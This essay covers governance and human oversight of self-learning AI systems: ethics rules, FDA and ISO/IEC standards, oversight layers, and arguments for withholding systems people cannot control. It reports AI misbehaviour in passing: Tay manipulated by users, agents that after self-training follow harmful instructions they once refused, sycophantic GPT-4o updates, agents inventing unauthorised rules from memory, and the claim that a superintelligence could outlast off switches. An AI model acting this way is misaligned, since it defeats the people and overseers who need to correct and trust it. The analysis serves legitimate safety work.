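# Human control of self-learning AI systems, and when to withhold a system that people cannot oversee

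## Self-learning systems and what it means to control them

A self-learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release because it learns from new data, feedback or its own experience. Several ethics codes include the rule that people should not use such a system if they cannot keep it under control. A plain version of the rule appears in the Algo.Rules, or *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the German think tank iRights.Lab published in March 2019.

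The seventh of the nine rules, "Safeguard manageability", requires everyone who takes part in developing and running a system to keep joint control over it, even where several departments share the work. The system's operations must never be too complex for people to oversee or change. This applies in particular to machine learning, where software derives its behaviour from data. If nobody can guarantee manageability, "the algorithmic system in question should not be used".

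The seventh is the only one of the nine rules under which operators should do without a system. Under the eighth, for instance, operators who find a harmful effect should trace its cause and adapt the system. Since a system has to stay manageable for as long as anyone uses it, the seventh rule bears on whether to withhold a system (not release it, or not put it to a given use) and whether to withdraw one that is already running.

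Work on the rules began with a workshop in May 2018. Two studies provided the theoretical basis, one on what makes codes of professional ethics succeed and one on the strengths and weaknesses of existing rules for algorithms. Over the summer of 2018 the Algo.Rules project consulted 40 experts from politics, business, civil society and universities, and at the end of the year it opened the draft to the public online. By the project's own count, almost 500 people have taken part, though they chose to do so, and people working in Germany did most of the drafting. The number of participants is some evidence that the rules are acceptable, but no evidence that organisations which follow them do less harm.

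The rules cover only systems with a significant effect, direct or indirect, on people's lives or on society. The project's examples are software that filters job applications, makes recommendations to police or courts, or makes decisions in diagnosing disease. The rules do not cover a pocket calculator. The greater a system's possible influence, the stricter the review should be. Besides programmers, the project addresses executives and clients, because they often set a system's goals. Compliance is voluntary. The project describes the rules as an offer to the public.

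The seventh rule does not specify how to measure complexity, how much capacity for oversight is enough, or what would count as a guarantee. To follow it, a manager first has to know what kind of system she has, and then what controlling it would involve.

### Locked and self-learning systems

Most people encounter both locked and self-learning systems in an ordinary week. The number-plate reader at a car park is typically locked. The manufacturer trained it on photographs before installing it, and it will give the same answer for the same photograph unless a technician loads a new version. A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever its user marks a message as junk is self-learning, so two people who start with identical filters will have different ones within months.

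In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, that distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and use does not change it. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined process of learning and updating. It learns, for example, from new cases added to its training data, and the update occurs when the new version goes into service. The same scan can therefore produce different results before and after an update. Up to 2019, the FDA had typically cleared only locked algorithms for sale.

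The FDA sensibly treated locked systems, which stay fixed, and continuously learning systems as ends of a spectrum. A model that retrains once a month falls between them, because it is locked between updates. *Information technology* (2022), a vocabulary from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines continuous learning as incremental training that takes place while the system is in operation.

The difference matters because a test before release is evidence only about the tested version. If that version is locked, the evidence stays useful as long as the system's surroundings stay roughly the same. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* describes data drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives, which can worsen its performance even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, hospitals change how they collect data, and diseases become more or less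 common. So locking a system does not keep it accurate. A self-learning system is open to the same drift and also changes through its own updates. These updates may correct for the drift or add new errors, but in either case the old test results describe a version that is no longer running.

### Controllability

ISO/IEC's technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (April 2024) gives a fuller account of control than the Algo.Rules do. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The system must be able to present its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. These two conditions correspond fairly closely to the two capacities in the seventh rule, overseeing and changing.

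The one large gap between the two texts is that the specification allows the controller to be a human "or another external agent", so a system that only a second program can steer would still qualify. That is too loose for a rule about human control, which needs to define controllability more strictly, as the property of a system that lets people observe its state, change its behaviour, take over from it and stop it in time to prevent harm.

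The ISO/IEC specification covers four areas, the first of which is observing and changing a system's state. A state is a stage of operation that shows in the system's internal parameters and outward behaviour. The specification recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it, and that qualified people be able to see it, for example in the system's logs. It also acknowledges that nobody can determine in advance the full range of outputs from deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, so there can always be states that the designers never identified. Taking "never" and "guaranteed" in the seventh rule literally would therefore mean rejecting every such system, so a workable interpretation can't require a complete list of everything the system might do.

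ISO/IEC also distinguish a system that fails from one that is unsafe. In their example, software that evaluates credit applications wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay, and it blocks the loan. They say the software has failed to work as specified but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. However, the same document defines a safe state as one without unwanted consequences, and a wrongful refusal seems to be an unwanted consequence. Wrong decisions about individuals are much of the harm that people worry about with job filters and court recommendations, so any definition of "safe" has to account for them.

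The second area is the transfer of control from one controller to another. The first controller hands over a set of control points, which are the places where someone can act on the system, such as a physical switch or a software function. Every transfer takes time, energy and other resources, and may have irreversible side effects. The third area is uncertainty during the transfer. A driver who grabs the wheel may not know whether the lane-keeping software has disengaged, and the software may be unable to detect reliably whether the driver is steering. Designers should therefore plan the handover to remove or at least reduce this uncertainty.

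The last area is verification and validation: people have to test whether control works. Of the four areas, this is probably the one that organisations skip most easily, because an off switch looks the same in the manual whether or not anyone has tested it. The specification has separate requirements for continuous learning systems, which makes sense because an update can change how a system responds to control as well as what it outputs. The lowest state on the scale is what ISO/IEC call the out-of-control state, an unsafe state in which the system can no longer receive or execute instructions. They list ordinary causes: a broken connection, a defect, a shortage of computing resources, or a security breach.

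Controllability is different from explainability, though people often confuse them. In the FDA glossary, an explanation tells us why a system made a particular decision. Control does not always depend on having one. A night-shift supervisor can shut down a sorting machine that is crushing parcels without knowing what went wrong inside it. ISO/IEC note that controllability can be important precisely where the underlying technique does not allow full explanation. Conversely, a scoring model may come with a clear account of every score and still be uncontrollable if it updates itself each night and nobody kept the earlier version. The Algo.Rules also treat the two separately, with intelligibility as the sixth rule and manageability as the seventh. The overseer must still be able to tell that an output is wrong, even if she does not know why.

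Controllability also differs from the presence of a human overseer. It is a property of the system, and ISO/IEC call it a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is work that people do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, warns that the presence of overseers does not guarantee any reduction in risk. Their presence may create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. When something then goes wrong, the blame can fall on the overseer instead of the designers or the organisation.

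### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues insist that an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, because oversight does not arise incidentally. An overseer may also be the system's user, as when a radiologist works with a diagnostic tool and corrects its mistakes, or may only monitor the tool's results without using it.

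Two common arrangements differ in what happens if the overseer does nothing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, so a loan refusal waits until an officer signs it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when software blocks suspicious card payments and a supervisor can release them. An inattentive human on the loop lets every error through. An inattentive human in the loop stops the work, or, more likely, signs without reading. (The FDA glossary uses "human in the loop" in another sense, for people who interact with a model to improve it, and readers of technical papers will meet both.)

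Both arrangements, as people usually describe them, concern single decisions. Gaube and colleagues place such work in the first of three layers.

- Real-time oversight means watching the system as it works and halting, modifying or overriding individual outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the report that an AI tool has drafted for one patient.
- Systemic oversight means watching how the system performs over many cases, and then recalibrating, redesigning or retraining it, or changing the way people work with it. A system designer tracks the tool's accuracy over weeks and eventually retrains it.
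- Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. A compliance officer at the hospital reads patients' reports and orders the tool's retraining.

A self-learning system needs all three, and the first is not enough on its own. Suppose a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans misses 4 per cent of bleeds in January and, several updates later, 8 per cent in June. A radiologist who reads 25 scans with a bleed each month should expect one miss a month at the old rate and two at the new one. But at the old rate, chance alone would give her two or more misses in about one month out of four, so she can learn very little from a month with two misses, even if she catches both. Across 20 such radiologists, who together read 500 scans with a bleed each month, the expected number of misses rises from 20 to 40. Chance typically shifts a monthly count of 20 by only four or five, so the change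 is clear in the pooled figures.

Unfairness between groups also can't be detected from a single decision. One wrongly rejected job application looks the same whether the software errs equally often for everyone or mostly for applicants over fifty. Only a comparison across many applications can show which is happening, so Gaube and colleagues argue that group fairness should be monitored by oversight that works on aggregate data.

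The systemic layer has the opposite weakness. It works over days or weeks, which is too slow for a patient who has a bleed this afternoon. The people who retrain the system also cannot always order a halt, and they may not want to if the organisation judges them by how much work the tool gets through. There is therefore a role for someone who has a legal or contractual duty and the authority to act on it. The layers also depend on each other for information. In the hospital example, the radiologist overrides a single output and reports the pattern of errors, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it fails. With a self-learning system, whoever approves an update should also tell the radiologists, because the tool may no longer make the mistakes they have learned to look for.

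The three-layer model is a framework, and nobody has yet used it to compare harm in organisations that have all three layers with harm in organisations that have one. Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the exercise exposed two official overseers who could each have left the job to the other. It is useful to find such a problem on paper before anyone relies on the arrangement, but the exercise does not show that the overseers would catch errors.

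The same researchers acknowledge that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that real-time oversight of systems of many interacting AI agents may be infeasible. They end their list of open problems by asking what normative, regulatory or design response is warranted where people cannot achieve meaningful oversight, but they don't answer the question. The seventh Algo.Rule is one blunt answer to it.

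Applying that answer to a real system takes seven steps. The first is to find out what the system can change after release, and the second is to limit those changes before they happen. The third is to check that the overseer has the time, information and authority to act, and the fourth is to measure whether overseers catch errors. The fifth is to make sure people can stop and replace the system. The sixth is to test it against ethical standards, and again after each change. The seventh is to decide whether to release, restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

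## The argument for withholding what people cannot control

Written out, the argument behind the seventh Algo.Rule takes five lines:

1. The system can do people serious harm.
2. It keeps changing in use, so tests before release do not cover what it will later become.
3. People must therefore be able to detect and correct its errors while it is in use.
4. With this system, they cannot.
5. So nobody should use it.

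The first line excludes trivial cases. A music service that misjudges a listener's taste does little harm, so nobody needs to withhold it. Tay, a chat robot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, is an example of the second line. Dhar, in *How can we control intelligent systems no one fully understands?*, recounts that within 24 hours its exchanges with users had turned Tay into an admirer of Hitler, and that Microsoft quickly shut it down. Any tests Microsoft ran before the launch were of a program that behaved quite differently a day later. Still, Microsoft could read what Tay wrote and switch it off, so the fourth line was not wholly true of Tay.

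Most critics attack the third line because it does not follow from the first two without two further assumptions, neither of them obvious. One is that once testing reaches its limits, human correction is the only protection left. The other is that it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without that protection, even if they would be worse off without the system.

### Learning and responsibility

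Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), reached the first four lines by asking whom to blame when a learning machine does damage. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold a person responsible only for what she controls, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If it burns down a house in ordinary use, the owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the maker is.

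No manual can list what a machine will do after it has learned from its surroundings. Matthias imagines a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss a meeting at great cost. The operator did not command this, and the maker could not have predicted it, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. The delay was not a manufacturing defect either, because the lifts use reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which some errors are expected. A mathematical proof that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest average wait does not rule out a very long wait before then. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the lifts to be blamed for the damage.

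He also argues that supervision is sometimes impossible. The machine may have better information than the supervisor, as with a diagnostic tool in a village without a specialist, or it may handle too many variables too quickly, as with sixteen lifts serving ninety floors. He adds that nobody would need the machine if a human expert could check every output.

Yet Matthias rejects the conclusion. He calls doing without such machines "not a realistic option". He argues that fixed programs cannot cope with tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis, and that most citizens would not accept leaving those tasks undone. This forecast is the weakest part of his paper, and in American medicine it was wrong for a long time. For fifteen years after Matthias wrote, with the FDA typically clearing only locked algorithms, American medicine mostly did without devices that learn in use, and it did not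 have to give up machine learning.

The responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias suggests. Perhaps nobody controls what the lifts do on a given day, but somebody chose to install them, knowing that they would learn. Matthias allows in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. The decision to release a system is the last point at which a person has full control, so it is sensible to hold whoever makes that decision responsible, as a rule about withholding does.

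### Who has to prove that oversight works

When it is unclear who is responsible for a system's mistake, institutions tend to blame the people most directly involved. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes how police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false match by face-recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the people who operated it.

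More broadly, he criticizes policies that permit government algorithms on condition that a human oversees each decision. He collected 41 such policy documents from around the world and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms, most of which suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. (Step 4 covers the experiments.) If he is right, these policies are themselves harmful, because they let an agency adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to improve or reject.

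Green's best example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an offender is to reoffend, provided the judges kept their own discretion. Green replies that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight. More generally, if a tool is acceptable only with human oversight, the case for using it depends on whether that oversight works.

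So he reverses the burden of proof, and an agency that proposes human oversight would have to show that it works before adopting the algorithm. The agency would first study how laypeople use the tool in a laboratory, then how its own practitioners use it, and would plan how to monitor them afterwards. It would also publish a written justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, in which the city council decides.

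This changes the fourth line of the argument from "people cannot correct its errors" to "nobody has shown that they can", which is much easier to establish, so the rule will block many more systems. That is a fair default where the evidence against oversight is as strong as Green believes, and the agency also holds the data and can run the tests. But a small agency that cannot afford the study may have to give up a tool that its staff could have overseen.

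Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. For these cases, he too denies that people must be able to correct each error during use. He considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests on the task at hand and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development. He sets a higher standard when the stakes are higher. He has in mind algorithms that follow predetermined rules. An algorithm that retrains itself would need new tests after each update.

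### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has applied a version of this argument to autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, so whoever activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The ICRC has urged governments since 2015 to agree limits on them. It wants a ban on those designed or used in a way that prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.

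The ICRC's reasoning differs from the general argument in one respect, which is that people must be able to predict what a weapon will do before they use it, rather than correct it during use. The law of war obliges those who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot carry out these duties, however closely she watches it afterwards. The ICRC's ban would therefore also cover weapons that never learn, if their surroundings make them unpredictable enough.

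The ICRC (2026) repeated the call in a March 2026 paper but changed the wording slightly, to "understood, predicted or explained". The earlier wording covers a weapon that fails any one of the three tests. On a natural reading, the later wording covers only a weapon that fails all three, so it would permit one that people can predict but not explain. The committee probably didn't intend the difference, but it matters for a rule about control because people can often control a machine that they can't explain.

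The same paper argues that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon was in wide use, and cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets and the later protocol against blinding lasers. These are good precedents for acting early, but weaker ones for banning something because it is unpredictable, since governments knew well what an exploding bullet or a blinding laser would do to a person.

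The ban is still a proposal. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. A month before the Geneva meeting, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Existing humanitarian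 law still applies to these weapons in the meantime.

The ICRC also wants limits on autonomy rather than a complete ban. Its official Cordula Droege described the aim as "red lines that should never be crossed" (The News International, *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*). A general rule should likewise cover only particular systems in particular uses.

### When the machine is better than its overseer

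Zerilli and colleagues (2019) accept that people cannot properly supervise a very reliable machine, but still conclude that an organisation may use one. They draw on human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, to identify four difficulties. The overseer cannot follow what the machine is doing, cannot keep her attention on a display where almost nothing happens, comes to trust the machine too much, and loses the skill to take over. Up to a point, these difficulties grow as the machine improves, because a system that nearly always works gives her little reason to stay alert. They doubt that training or warnings can cure this.

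Zerilli and colleagues argue that organisations should generally not use an algorithmic tool in high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human at that task or part of a task. Above that threshold, it hardly matters if the human just goes along with the machine, just as nobody needs to supervise an automatic gearbox. They therefore reject the third line of the argument, that people must be able to correct errors during use, but they would still withhold systems that are good enough to make overseers complacent and not good enough to work without them. They would allow some plainly weak tools, with great caution, because people don't trust those blindly.

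This reasoning has a problem even for locked systems. Zerilli and colleagues treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as roughly the same standard. That is true for gearboxes, but on hard tasks a system can be better than people and still make many errors. One of their own examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a group of legal experts. Anyone who deferred to the software would still have been wrong in one case out of four. If those errors do serious harm, the software's better record may be a good reason to prefer it, but not to stop looking for its errors.

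The larger difficulty is that a self-learning system's record comes mostly from its earlier versions. Suppose that specialists misread 4 per cent of a certain kind of scan, and that a tool which updates monthly has misread only 2 per cent over the past year, reading the same number each month. On that record, it errs half as often as the specialists. But the record would be the same if the first eleven versions misread 1.5 per cent and the twelfth, now in use, misreads 7.5 per cent. A single update would then have left the hospital relying on a tool that errs almost twice as often as its specialists, who by then would be in the habit of deferring to it.

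The hospital could test the version in use, but it would need about 300 scans with known diagnoses for every update. If the new version makes six errors in 300 scans, the hospital can be reasonably confident that it beats the specialists' 4 per cent error rate, since a tool with a true error rate of 4 per cent would make six or fewer errors less than one time in twenty. If the true diagnosis takes a year to emerge and the tool updates monthly, the answers for new scans will arrive too late to test each version before the next update. The hospital would have to use old scans and hope that they still resemble those of its current patients.

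Defenders of the exception could reply that the track record belongs to the learning process, so a long run of good updates is a reason to trust the next one. This reply has some merit, but building such a record is slow. With monthly updates, the hospital would need five years to see 60 updates without a bad one. It could then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one update in twenty is bad, and only if future updates resemble past ones. The exception of Zerilli and colleagues does apply to a self-learning system, but each version needs its own record, and a system that changes after every case never keeps a version long enough to build one.

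### Costs, comparisons and barriers

Withholding a system can also harm people. A patient whose cancer a tool would have found is worse off if the clinic does without it, so on this objection, a lack of control is not enough by itself to justify withholding. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the status quo, because other reforms are available. That is true for a welfare agency with a budget, but less reassuring for a village with no pathologist.

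A better reply is that the clinic can usually keep the tool and withhold only the learning. Suppose a clinic sees 50 patients with lung cancer in a year, and its staff alone would recognise 20 of them. With a locked version of the tool they would find 40. With a self-learning version they would find 43 if the updates go well, but only 30 if they go badly. If the updates would have gone well, withholding the self-learning version means three fewer diagnoses, whereas withholding the tool altogether means 23 fewer. On these invented figures, the self-learning version finds more cancers on average than the locked one only if the chance of a bad year is below about 23 per cent, because it gains three diagnoses in a good year and loses ten in a bad one. Sometimes the chance will be that low, and then the objection succeeds. But somebody has to know the chance before relying on it, and a clinic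 that cannot detect a bad update has little way of finding out.

The reply is also weaker where conditions change quickly. The lifts in Matthias's example have to adapt when a week-long conference opens on the 34th floor, and a locked spam filter would soon be useless. In cases like these, locking the system can remove most of its value.

A second objection is that people are hard to control as well. Judges and caseworkers make mistakes and have prejudices, and nobody can inspect their reasoning directly, so it looks like a double standard to demand control only of machines. Green points out that institutions already have ways to constrain the discretion of officials, though he also cites research in which judges overrode risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways, so these checks are imperfect. But mistakes by a machine can spread further. If one of forty caseworkers becomes careless,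 she mishandles a fortieth of the files and her colleagues may notice, whereas an update that makes the office's only model error-prone affects every file at once. The objection does show that the machine should be compared with the best arrangement the organisation could otherwise have, rather than with perfection.

Control also comes in degrees, so "they cannot" in the fourth line is too crude. An overseer might catch nearly all of a system's arithmetical errors and hardly any of its unfair refusals. The rule can still set a limit, just as engineers set a weight limit for a bridge that weakens gradually as it rusts. The ICRC's proposal uses the word "sufficiently" where such a limit belongs, but gives no figure. An organisation has to choose the figure for each kind of error, and it should do so before it sees the test results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the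 system achieved.

The last of these objections is that a well-designed barrier can do what a person can't. Nobody can check every dose that an automatic insulin pump delivers, but a simple circuit can block any dose above a fixed maximum. The objection is correct that protection during use doesn't have to come from a person. The ICRC (2019) noted that industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars have stringent requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation, "or fail-safe" design, as well as for predictability and limits on operation. People still exercise control through a barrier if they choose the limit and test that it works. The system must not be able to change the barrier by learning, and the barrier must match the harm, since a maximum dose doesn't protect a patient who gets too little insulin.

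### Whether control is impossible in principle

If no barrier or overseer could ever control an advanced system, the fourth line would be true of every advanced system and the rule would forbid them all. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He studies the worst case, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) that keeps improving its own design, because a method that controls the hardest system would also work on easier ones. That reasoning is sound, but we can infer little about easier systems from a failure to control the hardest one. Yampolskiy grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. He leaves to future work the cases in between, which include almost every system that a hospital or a public office might buy.

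He thinks that partial control will usually be insufficient, and that safety cannot be partial where the survival of humanity is at stake. That may be right, but people normally expect partial safety from a technology such as a diagnostic tool or a fraud detector, and the practical question is how safe it is.

Arguments that control is impossible often appeal to undecidability. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. So nobody can build a checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever produce a harmful output.

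These theorems show that every proposed checker fails on some program, but an engineer may still be able to check the particular program she is working on. She can also write it so that it is easy to check, or put it inside something simpler. No procedure can always tell whether any given program will stop, but a timer that cuts the power after ten seconds stops every program. The insulin pump works on the same principle. Let *f(x)* be the dose that the learned model proposes for a patient in condition *x*, and let *D* be the highest safe dose. If the pump delivers the smaller of *f(x)* and *D*, the patient never receives more than *D*, however the model changes. The engineer can prove this without knowing anything about the model.

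The proof assumes that the model cannot tamper with the limiter. That assumption is safe for a program that can only output a number, but much less safe for a system that can write software, use a network or persuade its operators. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that restricted environments, off switches and trip wires would be temporary measures at best against a superintelligence. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) reports that the ICRC said in November 2026 that AI systems were showing a potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The reply to the impossibility arguments is therefore strong for a deliberately limited system and weaker as the limits are removed, so whether people can control a system depends on the system in question.

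### The rule that survives

The second and third lines of the argument need the most revision. Testing can cover a changing system if the organisation tests each version before it runs, and correction by people is one of several forms of protection. With Green's burden of proof added, the rule becomes the following.

An organisation should withhold a self-learning system from any use in which it can do serious harm, unless the organisation has shown that, for each kind of serious error the system could make, the version about to run meets at least one of these conditions:

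- Overseers detect and correct enough of the errors before they cause damage. "Enough" is a minimum catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers detect and correct, and the organisation sets it before testing.
- A barrier that the system cannot change keeps the damage below a limit that the organisation also sets in advance.
- In tests of that version, the system makes significantly fewer such errors than the best available alternative, which may be a locked version of the same system.

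Whichever condition the system meets, people must also be able to stop it and continue the task with a fallback method that doesn't use it, because a system that is better than its overseers today may no longer be better after the next update.

Serious harm includes physical injury and wrong decisions about individuals, such as a refused benefit or a false accusation. The time to harm is how long people have after an error to correct it before it causes damage. It may be weeks for a letter that stops a payment and less than a second for a car.

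After an update, the organisation has to show again that the system meets the conditions, or show why the old evidence still applies. Until then, it keeps using the last version that passed, or uses the fallback. If, for some serious error, a system already in service no longer meets any of the conditions, the organisation should restrict it to uses where that error cannot occur, or withdraw it.

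Meeting the conditions is necessary for using a system, but it does not make every use right. Green, for instance, objects that police face recognition would be unjust even if it were accurate and officers oversaw it perfectly.

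## Step 1: Find out what the system can change after release

Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested, so the assessor has to know when a new version begins. Buyers often know that a product "learns" but not which part learns, how often, or from whose data. The assessor therefore starts by listing everything that can change the system's behaviour after release, including changes that her own organisation did not order.

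The example in this step and the later ones is an invented benefits office that receives 10,000 applications a month. A model flags 500 of them for investigation as possible fraud. Five caseworkers review the flags. Each has 40 hours a month for this work, and each review takes 30 minutes. Investigators record whether they found fraud, and the office retrains the model on their findings once a month.

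### The inventory

Most learning after release takes one of five forms. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

| Form | What changes | How fast | What triggers it | Who sees it | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous updating | The model's weights | Minutes to hours | Ordinary use | Usually only the developer | Yes, if the developer saved earlier versions |
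| Scheduled retraining | The weights, all at once | Weeks to months | A date, or a fall in accuracy | The team that retrains the model | Yes, if the team kept the old version |
| Rankings or prices that follow clicks or sales | The order of items, or the price | Seconds to days | Customers' behaviour | Each customer sees only her own list or price | The settings, yes; past sales, mostly no |
| Memory and self-written instructions in agents | Notes, rules and tools that the agent keeps | After any task | A finished task, or feedback on it | Nobody, unless someone reads the files | One note is easy to delete, but what the agent built on it is hard to find |
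| Updates from an outside supplier | Potentially everything | Whenever the supplier chooses | The supplier's decision | The supplier, and the customer if the supplier announces it | Only if the supplier still offers the old version |

Continuous updating and scheduled retraining differ mainly in pace, but the pace determines whether anyone can test a version before the next one replaces it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a very fast case. Tab, a feature of the programming software Cursor, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The developers release a version, record which suggestions users accept or reject, and have the data for the next round of training within 1.5 to 2 hours. No customer could test every version at that pace, so she has to rely on the developer's tests and should record this in her inventory.

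Managers easily overlook changes in rankings and prices, because nobody announces a release when they happen. If a shop's software learns to show more expensive insurance to older customers, managers can only discover this by comparing the lists that many customers see.

Agents are the hardest systems to inventory. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found agents that update their weights, memory entries, tools, stored skills and workflows. They distinguish whether an agent may store an item from whether that item may affect later actions. Suppose an office agent notes that a manager once approved a payment by telephone. The note is harmless, but it becomes dangerous if the agent later turns it into a rule that a telephone call is enough, even though nobody added false information. The inventory should therefore record where the agent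 keeps each kind of stored item and what that item may influence.

The same survey found little research on undoing such changes. Many studies test whether a defence blocks a bad action at the time, but few trace the rules and skills that an agent derived from a bad item, remove them, and check that the behaviour does not return when the agent resumes learning. An assessor who writes "yes" in the last column for an agent should be able to cite a test.

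A supplier's updates can change a system even when the customer thinks she has bought a locked one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, in about a year. OpenAI did not announce the latest update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A customer who had tested ChatGPT in mid-April was using a noticeably different model on April 26.

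At the benefits office, the monthly retraining is the obvious change to list. The assessor should also ask whether a supplier can update the software that reads scanned forms, since an update alters the model's inputs and therefore its flags. She should ask how many months of findings each retraining uses and whether anything adjusts the score at which the model flags an application. If the office always flags the 500 highest-scoring applications, the number of flags will stay at 500 however badly the scores deteriorate.

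### Drift and forgetting

Retraining often helps with data drift, but the model also learns mistakes in the new data. Suppose the office introduces a new form in May, and many honest applicants misread its question about household income. Some investigators record the wrong answers as fraud. When the office retrains the model in June, the model learns to treat this misreading as a sign of fraud, and it may continue to do so after the office corrects the form. A locked model could also have flagged these people in May, but it would not have learned from the mistaken fraud records.

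Caseworkers who see one flag at a time might not notice the model drifting, so the office needs someone to monitor it for drift, as clinical safety officers do in Gaube and colleagues' hospital example.

Retraining can also erase abilities a model already has. It changes the same weights those abilities depend on, so the model may lose an ability that the new data does not exercise. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. For example, the office's model might stop recognising a rare type of identity fraud after a year of retraining on data that contains no examples of it.

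Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something similar in an agent that operates a computer. It trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks, chosen according to its recent failures. After the training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided. The researchers also tested models that had trained on tasks the models had generated themselves, and all of these became less safe. When the researchers repeated one such training run and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually over 200 steps.

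The decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful, so screening the data would not have prevented it. Another round of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. An organisation that tests an update only for the intended improvement will miss such losses, so it also needs to repeat the tests that the old version passed. This is one reason for the approval gates in Step 2.

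### Manipulation by users

If a system learns from its users, people who want to damage it can help train it. The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that by 25 March Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

Dhar concluded from Tay that adaptive machines are very difficult to control in complex environments. He cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people who cannot interfere effectively with a machine had better be sure it has the right purpose. An assessor can also draw a narrower lesson from Tay. She should ask who can supply the data the system learns from, and how many people it would take to change its behaviour. With a public chatbot, anyone with an account may be able to supply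 that data.

The benefits office is better protected because investigators rather than applicants decide what counts as fraud. Applicants can still influence the model indirectly. If a fraud ring discovers which answers avoid a flag, its applications go uninvestigated, and the office has no findings to train the model to recognise them.

### A poor feedback signal

Developers usually can't measure what they want, so they train on something that is easier to record, such as a click, a rating or a confirmed case of fraud. Training then improves the recorded quantity, whether or not it improves what the developers want.

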